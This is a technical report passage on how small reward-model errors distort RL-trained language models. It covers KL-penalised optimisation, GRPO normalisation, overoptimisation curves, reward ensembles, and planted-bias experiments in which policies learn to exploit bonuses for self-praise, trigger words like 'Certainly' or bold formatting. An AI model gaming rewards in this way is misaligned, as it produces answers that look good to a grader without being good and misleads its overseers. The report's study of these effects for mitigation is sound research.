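The assumption of normality becomes implausible in the lower rows. At β = 0.1 the average true reward would be ten standard deviations above where it started, and no language model has responses that good. The odds multiplier doesn't depend on this assumption, but the KL divergence does. If quality has a ceiling that many responses reach, the policy soon can gain no more from quality, and the feature can spread with little increase in KL divergence. In the extreme case where all responses are equally good, raising the feature's share of responses from 10% to 45% takes only 0.4 nats,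 so a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small distortion.

### What gradient training does on the way

Shapira and colleagues describe PPO as approximating the optimal policy when it runs close to convergence and the network is flexible enough, but many runs stop long before convergence. With the coefficient of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, the optimal policy would multiply the feature's odds by e^200, far more than any run does. When a run stops that early, the change in the odds depends on the path that training takes.

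Shang and colleagues study this path for a single prompt, with exact gradients and no KL penalty. A policy computes its probabilities from logits, one number per response, and the difference between two logits is the log-odds of one response over the other. In the simplest version of their model, where responses share no parameters, training moves each logit at the rate

probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

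A response's logit rises at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average, so the score matters less for rare responses. A response with a probability of 50% and a score 0.1 above average has its logit rise at a rate of 0.05. One with a probability of 1% and a score 1.0 above average rises at 0.01, five times more slowly despite its higher score. The optimal-policy formula does not weight scores by probability in this way.

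Some reward errors are therefore nearly harmless. A response that scores below the average loses probability, and it keeps losing probability because the average only rises during training in this model. If the reward model adds 0.2 to a response that is one point below average, the response's probability falls a little more slowly. Shang and colleagues note an exception for responses that resemble high-scoring ones, which can gain probability along with them because the same parameters affect both.

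Errors on improbable responses matter little for a different reason. Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model overrates one bizarre response by 3 points, and the reference policy writes it once in 10^12 attempts. At β = 0.1, the error multiplies the response's odds by e^30, about 10^13, so the optimal policy writes it more than 90% of the time. But a training run that samples a few million responses will almost certainly never sample this one, and so never reward it. Shang and colleagues prove that even with exact gradients, which take every response into account, such errors have almost no effect for a limited time.

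The guarantee needs a time limit, and the proven limit is short. For an error of 0.2 and response features of unit length, the error shifts no outcome's probability by more than one percentage point up to time 1 if the affected responses have a combined starting probability below about 1 in 200,000. Extending the guarantee to time 2 requires a starting probability below about 1 in 5 billion. This is a worst-case bound, and real errors may stay harmless for much longer, but it gives no useful guarantee for a feature that 10% of responses have.

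A favoured feature also differs from a single odd response because many responses share it. Suppose one parameter of the policy raises or lowers the logits of all responses with the feature together. Each response contributes to the gradient for this parameter, and the contributions add up to p(1 − p) × δ if the feature is unrelated to quality. For this to work, the feature as a whole must be common, even if each response with it is rare.

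The starting frequency then matters much more than it does in the closed-form optimum. In the time it takes this parameter to bring a feature from 10% to 45%, a feature with the same offset that starts at 1% reaches only 1.14%. The optimal policy at β = 0.1 would multiply both features' odds by 7.4, bringing the rarer one to 6.9%. The rarer feature won't stay rare indefinitely, because its growth speeds up as it becomes more common. In real runs, optimisers such as Adam, which rescale small gradients, will change these times.

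Because prompts share parameters, their updates also add up. A bonus that applies to every kind of prompt moves the shared parameter at every step, whereas one that applies to a tenth of prompts moves it a tenth as often. In the toy model from the post *Physics of RL*, more diverse training can similarly make policies that deliberately reason about how to get reward dominate, even if such reasoning is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general tool, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. For offsets, such a decomposition could help separate growth that a bonus causes from growth that comes with better answers.

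The same dynamics can make some errors worse than the optimal policy alone would suggest. Shang and colleagues prove that a common response of middling quality can attract nearly all the probability before training finds a better but rarer one. In one of their simulations, the best response scored 1, a more common one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy concentrated on the 0.8 response and stalled there, because gradients nearly vanish once a policy almost always gives the same answer. Wrongly scoring that response at −1 helped, because the policy then went straight to the best one.

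If an offset lifts a common, poor response from just below the average score to just above it, training will at first make that response more common, even when much better responses have much higher scores. This can last a long time if the better responses are rare.

Shang and colleagues saw a related effect in a language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two formatting constraints, giving half a point for each one satisfied. When one constraint was noticeably easier at the start, the policy sometimes learned only that one, while rewarding only responses that met both constraints taught it both. Partial credit worked well for some other pairs, so the initial success rates alone do not determine the outcome.

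### How dividing by the group's spread enlarges an offset

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores, as GRPO does and as Soubki and colleagues did in their simulation, adds another effect. Suppose half of the responses in a large group have the feature, δ = 0.2, and the feature is unrelated to quality. The standard deviation of the scores is then √(s² + 0.01), where s is the standard deviation of true quality.

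If s is 1, the bonus is worth 0.2 after the division, the same as before. If s is 0.2, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.22 and the bonus is worth about 0.9. If the responses are all equally good, the bonus is worth 2.

Dividing the scores on a prompt by 0.22 has the same effect on its optimal policy as multiplying β by 0.22. With β = 0.1 and a feature that starts at 50%, the optimal frequency rises from 88% to above 99.9%, if the divisor stays fixed. So GRPO in effect optimises hardest on the prompts where the responses differ least in quality, which is where an offset makes up the largest part of the score differences. Easy questions are likely examples, since most answers to them are good. The problem may also grow during training, as the policy's responses become more alike in quality.

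Whether this increases distortion overall depends on the mix of prompts, because the division shrinks the offset on prompts with a spread above 1. A developer can therefore gauge the pressure on a feature under GRPO by comparing the offset with the spread within each prompt's group, not with the spread across the whole dataset.

### Typicality bias as a test of the formula

The offsets so far have been bonuses for having a feature. Labellers may also prefer familiar text, which gives the reward model a graded offset. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this preference, called typicality bias: annotators tend to favour responses to which base models assign higher probability, even between responses matched on correctness.

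A simple way to model it is to let the graded feature be the logarithm of the response's probability under the reference policy, with a bonus of α per nat:

proxy reward = true reward + α × ln(reference probability)

Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

optimal probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true reward / β)

The offset raises the reference probabilities to a power above 1, which makes common responses more common and rare ones rarer. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the power is 2. If the reference policy tells one joke ten times as often as another, equally good one, the optimal policy tells it a hundred times as often. At β = 0.05, the power is 3 and the ratio is 1,000. This distortion doesn't lower the true reward per response, because the jokes are equally good, but a user who asks for several jokes will keep hearing the same one.

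The evidence agrees with the direction of this prediction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites findings that preference optimisation makes responses less diverse. Its own experiments concern supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example texts, and they show no general tendency. Outputs can be more or less varied than the target, depending on the model and dataset.

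Reduced diversity after preference training is weak evidence for typicality bias, though, because any reward that separates good responses from bad ones concentrates probability on the good ones. A sharper test would use prompts with many equally good answers, such as naming a random city. The formula leaves the relative probabilities of these answers unchanged if there is no typicality offset, but with one, the log-odds between any two of them should grow by the same factor, 1 + α/β, which should be larger when β is smaller.

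The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Verbalized Sampling, a way around the problem that needs no further training. The user asks the model for several responses with their probabilities, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Collecting more comparisons would not remove the offset. If annotators prefer familiar text, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will also score such text higher.

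## How much true quality is lost: bounds and simulated-preference experiments

Unlike the reward model in the running example, a real one may give its bonus mainly to worse responses, in which case making the feature more common lowers true reward. A short proof shows that this loss is limited if the bonus is small on every response.

### A limit on the harm

Suppose that every response's proxy reward exceeds its true reward by between 0 and δ. The excess may follow a feature, or it may vary from one response to the next in the most harmful way possible. Among the n responses that best-of-n draws, let B be the truly best one and S the selected one. Then

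true reward of S ≥ proxy reward of S − δ ≥ proxy reward of B − δ ≥ true reward of B − δ

The first step holds because the excess is at most δ, the second because S has the highest proxy reward, and the third because the excess is never negative. So for any n, best-of-n returns a response whose true quality is within δ of the best one drawn. The average loss in the running example is far below this limit. At n = 64, the offset changes the winner in 4.9% of cases and lowers true quality by less than 0.2 each time, so the average loss is under 0.01.

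The same three steps work for KL-penalised training, with policies in place of responses. Here the true objective is the average true reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The policy that is optimal for the proxy reward comes within δ of the highest possible true objective. The reference policy has zero KL penalty, so the trained policy's average true reward is at most δ below the reference policy's, and an offset of 0.2 cannot by itself make true reward collapse.

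At a fixed β, though, true reward can fall by more than δ compared with training without the offset. Suppose the reference policy writes an excellent answer worth 1.48 once in a million attempts, and otherwise writes an ordinary answer worth 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes the excellent answer 73% of the time. If the reward model adds 0.2 to the ordinary answer, that share drops to 27% and the average true reward falls from 1.08 to 0.39. The true objective loses only 0.05, because the policy now moves 3.1 nats from the reference policy instead of 9.5. In effect, the offset cancels part of the optimisation, and a smaller β would restore it.

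For policies with the same KL budget, the loss of true reward itself is at most δ. In the running example at β = 0.1, spreading the feature uses 0.4 nats of the policy's 50-nat KL budget. Using those 0.4 nats to improve quality instead would have raised true reward by about 0.04.

The proof assumes that training reaches the optimal policy, so it does not cover a run that stops while a common, poor response is still gaining probability. Apart from such runs, true reward can collapse only if the reward model's error is large on some responses.

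### Errors that are small only on average

Developers can't check the error on every response, so in practice they can only estimate an average, which can hide the errors that matter. The offset in the standing example has a mean squared error of 0.004 (0.2 squared, on 10% of responses). A second reward model that is perfect except on one response in 25,000, which it overrates by 10 points, has the same mean squared error. The table gives the average true reward under each reward model, assuming these rare responses are bad, with a true reward of −3.

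| Optimisation | Offset of 0.2 on 10% of responses | Error of 10 on 1 in 25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Best-of-1,024 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Best-of-25,000 | 4.1 | −0.4 |
| KL-penalised, β = 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| KL-penalised, β = 0.5 | 2.0 | −2.3 |

The two reward models are almost equally good under light optimisation, but under stronger optimisation the second one produces policies worse than the unoptimised policy. One response in 25,000 is common enough to come up in an ordinary training run.

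How fast the danger grows depends on how far optimisation concentrates probability. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this with a coverage coefficient: take responses from the target policy and average how many times more probable they are there than under the reference policy. For best-of-n the coefficient is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

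average error of the selected response ≤ √(n/2 × mean squared error)

At n = 64 the limit is 0.36, which is still useful. At n = 25,000 it is 7.1, and the rare error above averages 6.3, close to the limit. Huang and colleagues prove that this kind of growth is unavoidable in the worst case. For any method that has access only to the proxy reward and the reference policy's probabilities, some combination of true reward and reward model makes the method fall short of a good target policy by at least a quarter of √(coverage × mean squared error).

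KL-penalised training has a similar guarantee with a much larger constant. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the true reward lost is at most proportional to the root-mean-square error, but their worst-case constant grows exponentially in 1/β. For rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, it is about 5 billion. They conclude that reward hacking grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. For a fixed bonus, the odds multiplier e^(δ/β) does grow this way, but the loss of true reward need not. In the running example, their exact formula gives a loss of zero, however small β is.

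*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses an error measure with an adjustable setting. At 0 the measure equals the mean squared error, and as the setting grows it approaches the square of the largest error on any response. Both reward models in the table score 0.004 at a setting of 0. At 0.1, the model with the offset still scores 0.004, while the model with the rare error scores 6.3. A developer would need a very large sample to estimate the 6.3, because most samples of a few thousand responses contain none with the rare error.

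### Bonuses that keep growing

A bonus per unit of a graded feature has no fixed δ. Suppose that a reward model adds 0.002 for every token of length, that lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, and that length is unrelated to quality. The bonus is then worth 0.2 per standard deviation and flips about 6% of pairs. KL-penalised training moves the average length by

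bonus per token × variance of length / β

which at β = 0.1 is 0.002 × 10,000 / 0.1, or 200 tokens. Best-of-64 adds only about 46.

Two hundred extra tokens may do no harm, but they make the average trained response longer than 97.7% of the reference policy's responses, so the reward model is scoring lengths that were rare in its training data. Suppose that readers find answers tiresome beyond this point, and each further token lowers true reward by 0.005. The original comparisons would contain little evidence of this, since only 2.3% of responses were that long. At β = 0.05, the average response is 400 tokens longer than at the start, and the 200 tokens past the threshold lower true reward by about 1 point. This loss is five times the length bonus per standard deviation, and it keeps growing as β falls.

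For graded features, the size of the error on typical responses is a poor predictor of the eventual harm. The harm depends on whether the feature relates to quality in the same way outside the usual range.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The third way to escape the limit is for errors to have no practical maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. It proves that a policy can then reach any proxy reward, however high, while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy.

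Kwa and colleagues' construction makes huge errors more common while keeping them rare. Suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average proxy reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the original policy. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses also gains at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. In the second case 99.999% of responses are the same as before, so true reward hardly changes and the KL penalty is tiny. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

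These policies exist, but training may not find them, because a run will seldom sample such rare errors. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, then true reward instead grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Gui and colleagues work out the corresponding cases for best-of-n when true reward has a maximum. A very high score can come from a very good response or from a large error, and the tail of the error distribution determines which is more likely. For example, half the answers might be correct (worth 1) and half incorrect (worth 0), with an independent error added to each score.

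- If the errors are normal with standard deviation 1, the odds that an answer with score s is correct are e^(s − 1/2). They grow without limit, so accuracy approaches 100% as n grows.
- If the errors follow a Laplace distribution with scale 1, the odds stop growing at e, about 2.7 to 1. Accuracy levels off at 73%.
- If the errors have power-law tails, the odds return to 1 to 1 at extreme scores. Accuracy rises at first and then falls back to 50%, the same as choosing at random.

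Normally distributed errors are safe only if they are equally large for good and bad responses. When Gui and colleagues simulated errors that varied more on bad responses, best-of-n could do worse than random selection. In one of the settings where it failed, the reward model's ranking accuracy was still 82.8%. A fixed bonus differs from all of these errors because it never exceeds δ, so it cannot account for the score of an extreme response, however large n is.

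Tests of one real reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, suggest that its errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues used it to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have moved the policy 13 nats but raised its average score by less than 0.03. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

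### Measured declines under best-of-n

Best-of-n sometimes makes real results worse. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a small Llama model answered school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and an open reward model called OASST picked among the answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Huang and colleagues had earlier found the same rise and fall on GSM8K with the same reward model.

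Yu and colleagues blame responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and they tested a remedy. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses, then subtracted its prediction error from the reward score. This lowered the scores of unusual responses, where the network's predictions are poor. Accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 rose to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, choosing the most typical response without using the reward score gave 22.1%. This method would not so easily remove a broad offset on common responses, so the error looks like the kind that is small on average but large in rare cases.

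Gui and colleagues found few such failures at the top of the score range when they examined 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, with 32 responses per prompt. All were in code generation. However, 32 responses are too few to reveal the rarest failures.

### The gold-model experiment

Measuring quality in open-ended chat is harder than counting correct answers to mathematics problems, because researchers need thousands of judgements at every stage of optimisation, which is too expensive to get from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense with a method that most later work has copied. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They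 held back 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

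reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

Gao and colleagues call the coefficients α and β, but this report uses a and b to avoid a clash with the KL coefficient. Each method has its own values of a and b. The coefficient a sets the initial rate of improvement, and b sets how soon the decline comes. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the score peaks at about 1,400 samples, but losing all of the gain would take around 10^11 samples. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1).

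Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the prediction held.

With larger proxies, true quality declined later, because b fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. For reinforcement learning, a could be held constant across sizes. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Four times as much data improved the results, but four passes over the same data did no better than one. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the smaller one, so it gained less from optimisation, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

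Adding an explicit KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve and to overoptimise. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since compared several methods with the highest reward mathematically possible at each divergence. Best-of-n came close to that limit, while PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, fell well short. Much of a trained policy's divergence evidently adds no reward, so the same number of nats can mean quite different amounts of optimisation.

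Later work supports the general pattern, but not a single formula that holds in every setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO-type methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model. In its experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization, which suggests that length was not its only cause.

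*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proposes that performance grows in proportion to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. The formula fits its data closely and levels off where the curves of Gao and colleagues turn down. It also makes extra data look expensive. Once the data are the limit, doubling the useful KL budget takes the square of the original number of comparisons, so 90,000 would have to become 8 billion.

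### What a fixed offset could explain in these curves

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores is unavoidable whenever the proxy contains noise, because selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. Gao and colleagues show that if the error is independent of true reward, and is either normal or confined to a narrow range, the true reward rises by a fraction

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

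of the proxy's rise. The fixed bonus in the standing example is a case of the narrow-range kind. Its variance is 0.0036, so true reward rises by 99.6% of what the proxy promises. An offset of this sort can therefore account for a small part of the shortfall in a, the coefficient of initial improvement.

A uniformly small offset can't account for the b term, because such an offset keeps true reward within δ of the best available, whereas b eventually pulls the gold score below its starting point and keeps lowering it. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. Their example is a reward model that has learned that longer answers are always better, which amounts to a bonus per unit of length and so has no fixed δ. Kwa and colleagues suggest that in these experiments the error depended on true reward, so the responses with the largest errors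 were also worse than average.

The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it records average scores, not how often each feature appears. The same two coefficients combine the effects of noise, fixed bonuses, length slopes and rare disasters. The experiment also can't detect an offset that the gold model shares. If the InstructGPT reward model, which served as the gold model, overvalued length, then longer responses counted as a true improvement. Gao and colleagues name this mismatch between the labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work.

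The noise-free labels make the setting unusual in another way. A gold model that always prefers the higher score is never indifferent, so an offset of 0.2 lowers measured accuracy by a full percentage point, instead of the 0.05 points with human-like labels. Proxies trained on such labels get much clearer evidence against small offsets than real reward models do, and the gold-model design probably understates how common these offsets are. (Wolf and colleagues extended the design to several rounds of training.)

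### Why averaging reward models leaves a shared offset in place

Combining reward models should help if they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using the gold-model setting with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. To imitate disagreement between human labellers, they also ran a version in which 25% of the labels were wrong. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

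Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, using the lowest score or a disagreement penalty showed no overoptimization, with or without label noise. Using the plain average led to overoptimization when labels were noisy, plausibly because if one of five models overrates a response by 10 points, the average still overrates it by 2. Under PPO, the lowest-score and disagreement-penalty methods needed a KL coefficient of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

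These are good results against errors that differ between reward models. Randomly wrong labels favour no particular feature, however, so the experiment says little about a bonus that every member has learned. Suppose that member i gives a response

true reward + δz + its own error

Averaging shrinks the last term but leaves δz unchanged. Taking the lowest score also leaves δz unchanged, because all five scores contain it. The disagreement penalty doesn't remove it either, because the members agree on it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that, as the ensemble grows, the result approaches what training on the average reward model would produce, including any bias the members share.

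Averaging an ensemble's rewards can make the distortion slightly worse under best-of-n. If each member's own error has a standard deviation of 1, that noise partly masks an offset of 0.2, and best-of-64 with a single member raises the feature's frequency in the standing example from 10% to about 13%. Averaging five members reduces the noise, so the offset has more effect and the frequency rises to more than 14%. True quality also improves, so this is not an argument against ensembles.

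Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found shared errors in practice. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Reward models of the same size had nearly identical accuracy on held-out data, but two from different pretraining runs ranked different responses first among the same 16 more than half the time.

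Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models worked best. On summaries of Reddit posts, optimizing against the largest of these ensembles beat the starting policy in 90% of comparisons, against 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single models of the same size. Under reinforcement learning, scores from a larger evaluator still fell in some runs. Judgments from a separate language model, PaLM 2, showed more decline than the scores from the evaluator, which was trained on the same preference data as the reward models.

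Training against an ensemble of reward models can still amplify some habits. In the human comparisons for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were. If the policy also started at 8%, its odds of writing a list rose about 11-fold. Under the optimal-policy formula with β = 0.1, a reward bonus of only 0.24 would produce that increase, and a bonus that small is hard to see in the labels. Summaries of posts doubled in length and copied much more from the original, while summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

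Eisenstein and colleagues describe all of these as reward hacks. The list count is strong evidence of distortion, but it doesn't show that the lists were worse answers. Harm is more plausible for the factual summaries, because a summary can avoid errors by leaving out information that readers want.

### The same rise and fall with rubrics

For many open-ended tasks, developers now use rubrics. A language model checks each response against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that it judges the response to meet. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical rubrics, using the inexpensive GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both this judge and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of medical questions.

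The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The stronger judge's score fell more steeply on science questions, dropping about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

A fixed bias in the stronger judge could produce this pattern if the bias is against a feature that becomes more common as the policy is optimized. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias could not, because it would move the whole curve by a constant, but that is true only of a bias that affects every response equally. If the stronger judge took 10 points off answers with repeated headings, and the share of such answers rose from 10% to 90%, the policy's score would fall by 8 points with no real loss of quality. To explain the entire fall on science questions, the penalty would have to be at least 22 points.

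Other evidence makes a real decline more likely. Late in training, the science responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the training judge also accepted about 37% of science criteria that the stronger judge rejected. This error is too large for the bound on uniformly small errors to rule out such a decline.

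Yang and colleagues propose leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion is always worth exploiting. Leaving out about half raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. The method works best against shortcuts that satisfy only a few criteria. A style that raises the training judge's scores on every criterion would still earn its bonus at every step.

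## Experiments that plant a known error in the reward

In the gold-model experiments, nobody knew which errors the proxy reward models contained, so nobody could trace a decline to a particular error. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting an error into the reward themselves. They then know what triggers the error and how much reward it adds, and they can train a second policy without it for comparison. They also keep the unaltered reward, so they can measure how much the triggering feature spreads separately from how much quality falls.

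### A few hundred biased comparisons

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, planted their error in the preference data. They took 71,600 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-graded responses, and deleted those containing bold text or lists. Then they added a few pairs of responses that differed only in formatting, always marking the formatted one as preferred. They tested the resulting reward models by counting how often each one scored the formatted version higher in 200 matched pairs.

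| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500) | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% (about 1,000) | not reported | 79.5% |

With 200 test pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the first step for bold text could be chance, but the first step for lists is too large to be chance. Such a small number of training pairs is probably enough because a matched pair can teach the reward model only about formatting, and the cleaned data contain almost nothing to contradict it.

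These win rates measure how consistent the bonus is, not how large it is. A reward model that added 0.01 to every bold response and otherwise scored all responses equally would give bold responses a 100% win rate.

Best-of-n results give a rough estimate of the bonus that planted pairs create. Zhang and colleagues planted both biases in one reward model (0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs) and used it to select responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between n = 1 and n = 256, the share of responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The odds of bold text grew by a factor of 1.44. In the normal model of the standing example, the best of 256 responses scores about 2.8 standard deviations above average, so this factor corresponds to a bonus of about 0.13 standard deviations. The true bonus may be larger, because selection cannot change anything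 on prompts where the model always or never uses bold. But selecting with the reward model without planted pairs also made both formats more common, so the planted pairs did not cause all of the growth.

Training moved the policy much further. Zhang and colleagues started from a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely used bold text and trained it against the same reward model using offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO. Offline DPO used responses that the starting model had written to 60,000 prompts. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds and used new responses from the latest policy in each.

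| Policy | Bold | Lists | AlpacaEval win rate | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Iterative DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 100 and the odds of a list by 3.4. However, Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the iterative run with the unbiased reward model as a control, and one of their reference models suggests that this omission matters. It was trained from the same starting model with the same settings, but its reward model had learned from a larger set of ordinary preference data. This reference policy used bold text in 41.5% of its responses, more than any policy in the table. A separate offline DPO test did include the control, and there the reward model with planted bold pairs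 led to more bold text than the one without. Planted pairs can therefore increase a policy's use of bold text, but how much of the hundredfold increase they caused is unknown.

There is little sign that the formatting made answers worse. Scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, rose sharply, but its judge is GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in 80% of matched pairs and the plain version in only 1%, with ties in the rest. The mathematics scores are better evidence because bold text can't make a wrong answer correct. They rose under both kinds of DPO and fell by 3.3 points under PPO. Scores on harder mathematics and on programming barely changed.

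### A bonus added to a judge's score

The planted error closest to the offset δz comes from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on rubric scores. One judge graded each response, and a second added 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for its own answer or a fixed layout. They ran each feature separately on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench's medical questions.

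The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to use blessings on VerInstruct or the fixed layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that it produced them too rarely to discover the bonus.

In the other six runs, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. (Wang and colleagues date it to the step at which both the average bonus and the feature's share of high-scoring responses pass set thresholds, so even a feature that grows smoothly from a low frequency will seem to appear suddenly.) Exploitation mostly began sooner when the feature was more strongly associated with success early in training, as measured by the odds that a successful response had the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. On VerInstruct, this ratio was 1.09 for the chosen words, 0.86 for the layout and 0.53 for self-praise, and exploitation began at steps 116, 301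 and 478. On HealthBench, exploitation began at steps 68, 91 and 460 in the runs with ratios of 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57.

The covariance theorem predicts this pattern. Under weak optimisation, a feature grows in proportion to its full score advantage, which is the bonus plus any difference in true quality. If responses with the feature are worse, part of the bonus only offsets their lower quality. The results fit this relationship but can't establish it by themselves, because there were only six runs and they also differed in how common the feature was at the start.

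The bonuses also reduced quality. Training on HealthBench without a bonus raised the model's score on that benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose only to 44.4 with a bonus for the chosen words and 43.2 with one for blessings, and it fell to 36.1 with one for self-praise. On an instruction-following benchmark, the untrained model scored 31.7. Training on VerInstruct raised that to 33.3 without a bonus, but lowered it to 27.3 with the bonus for words or layout and 23.7 with the one for self-praise.

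Self-praise did the most harm, which makes sense at least on VerInstruct, where it was correlated with failure from the start. The harm from the chosen words is harder to explain, because on VerInstruct they were slightly correlated with success. Perhaps the bonus dominated the updates and left less pressure to improve the answers.

### Verifiers that accept a trigger

An error in a yes/no verifier can do more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained base models from the Qwen and OLMo families to add and subtract decimal numbers. Before training, the models answered 20.6% and 16.2% of problems correctly. Some verifiers made random errors, and others made systematic ones, such as accepting every response that contained a trigger word. The table gives the share of correct answers after training.

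| Verifier's error | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects answers with a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
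| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

The plateaus occur because once every response contains "Certainly", all of them earn full reward, and the policy gets no more information about arithmetic. An additive offset does not have this effect, because better answers still score higher even when every response has the feature.

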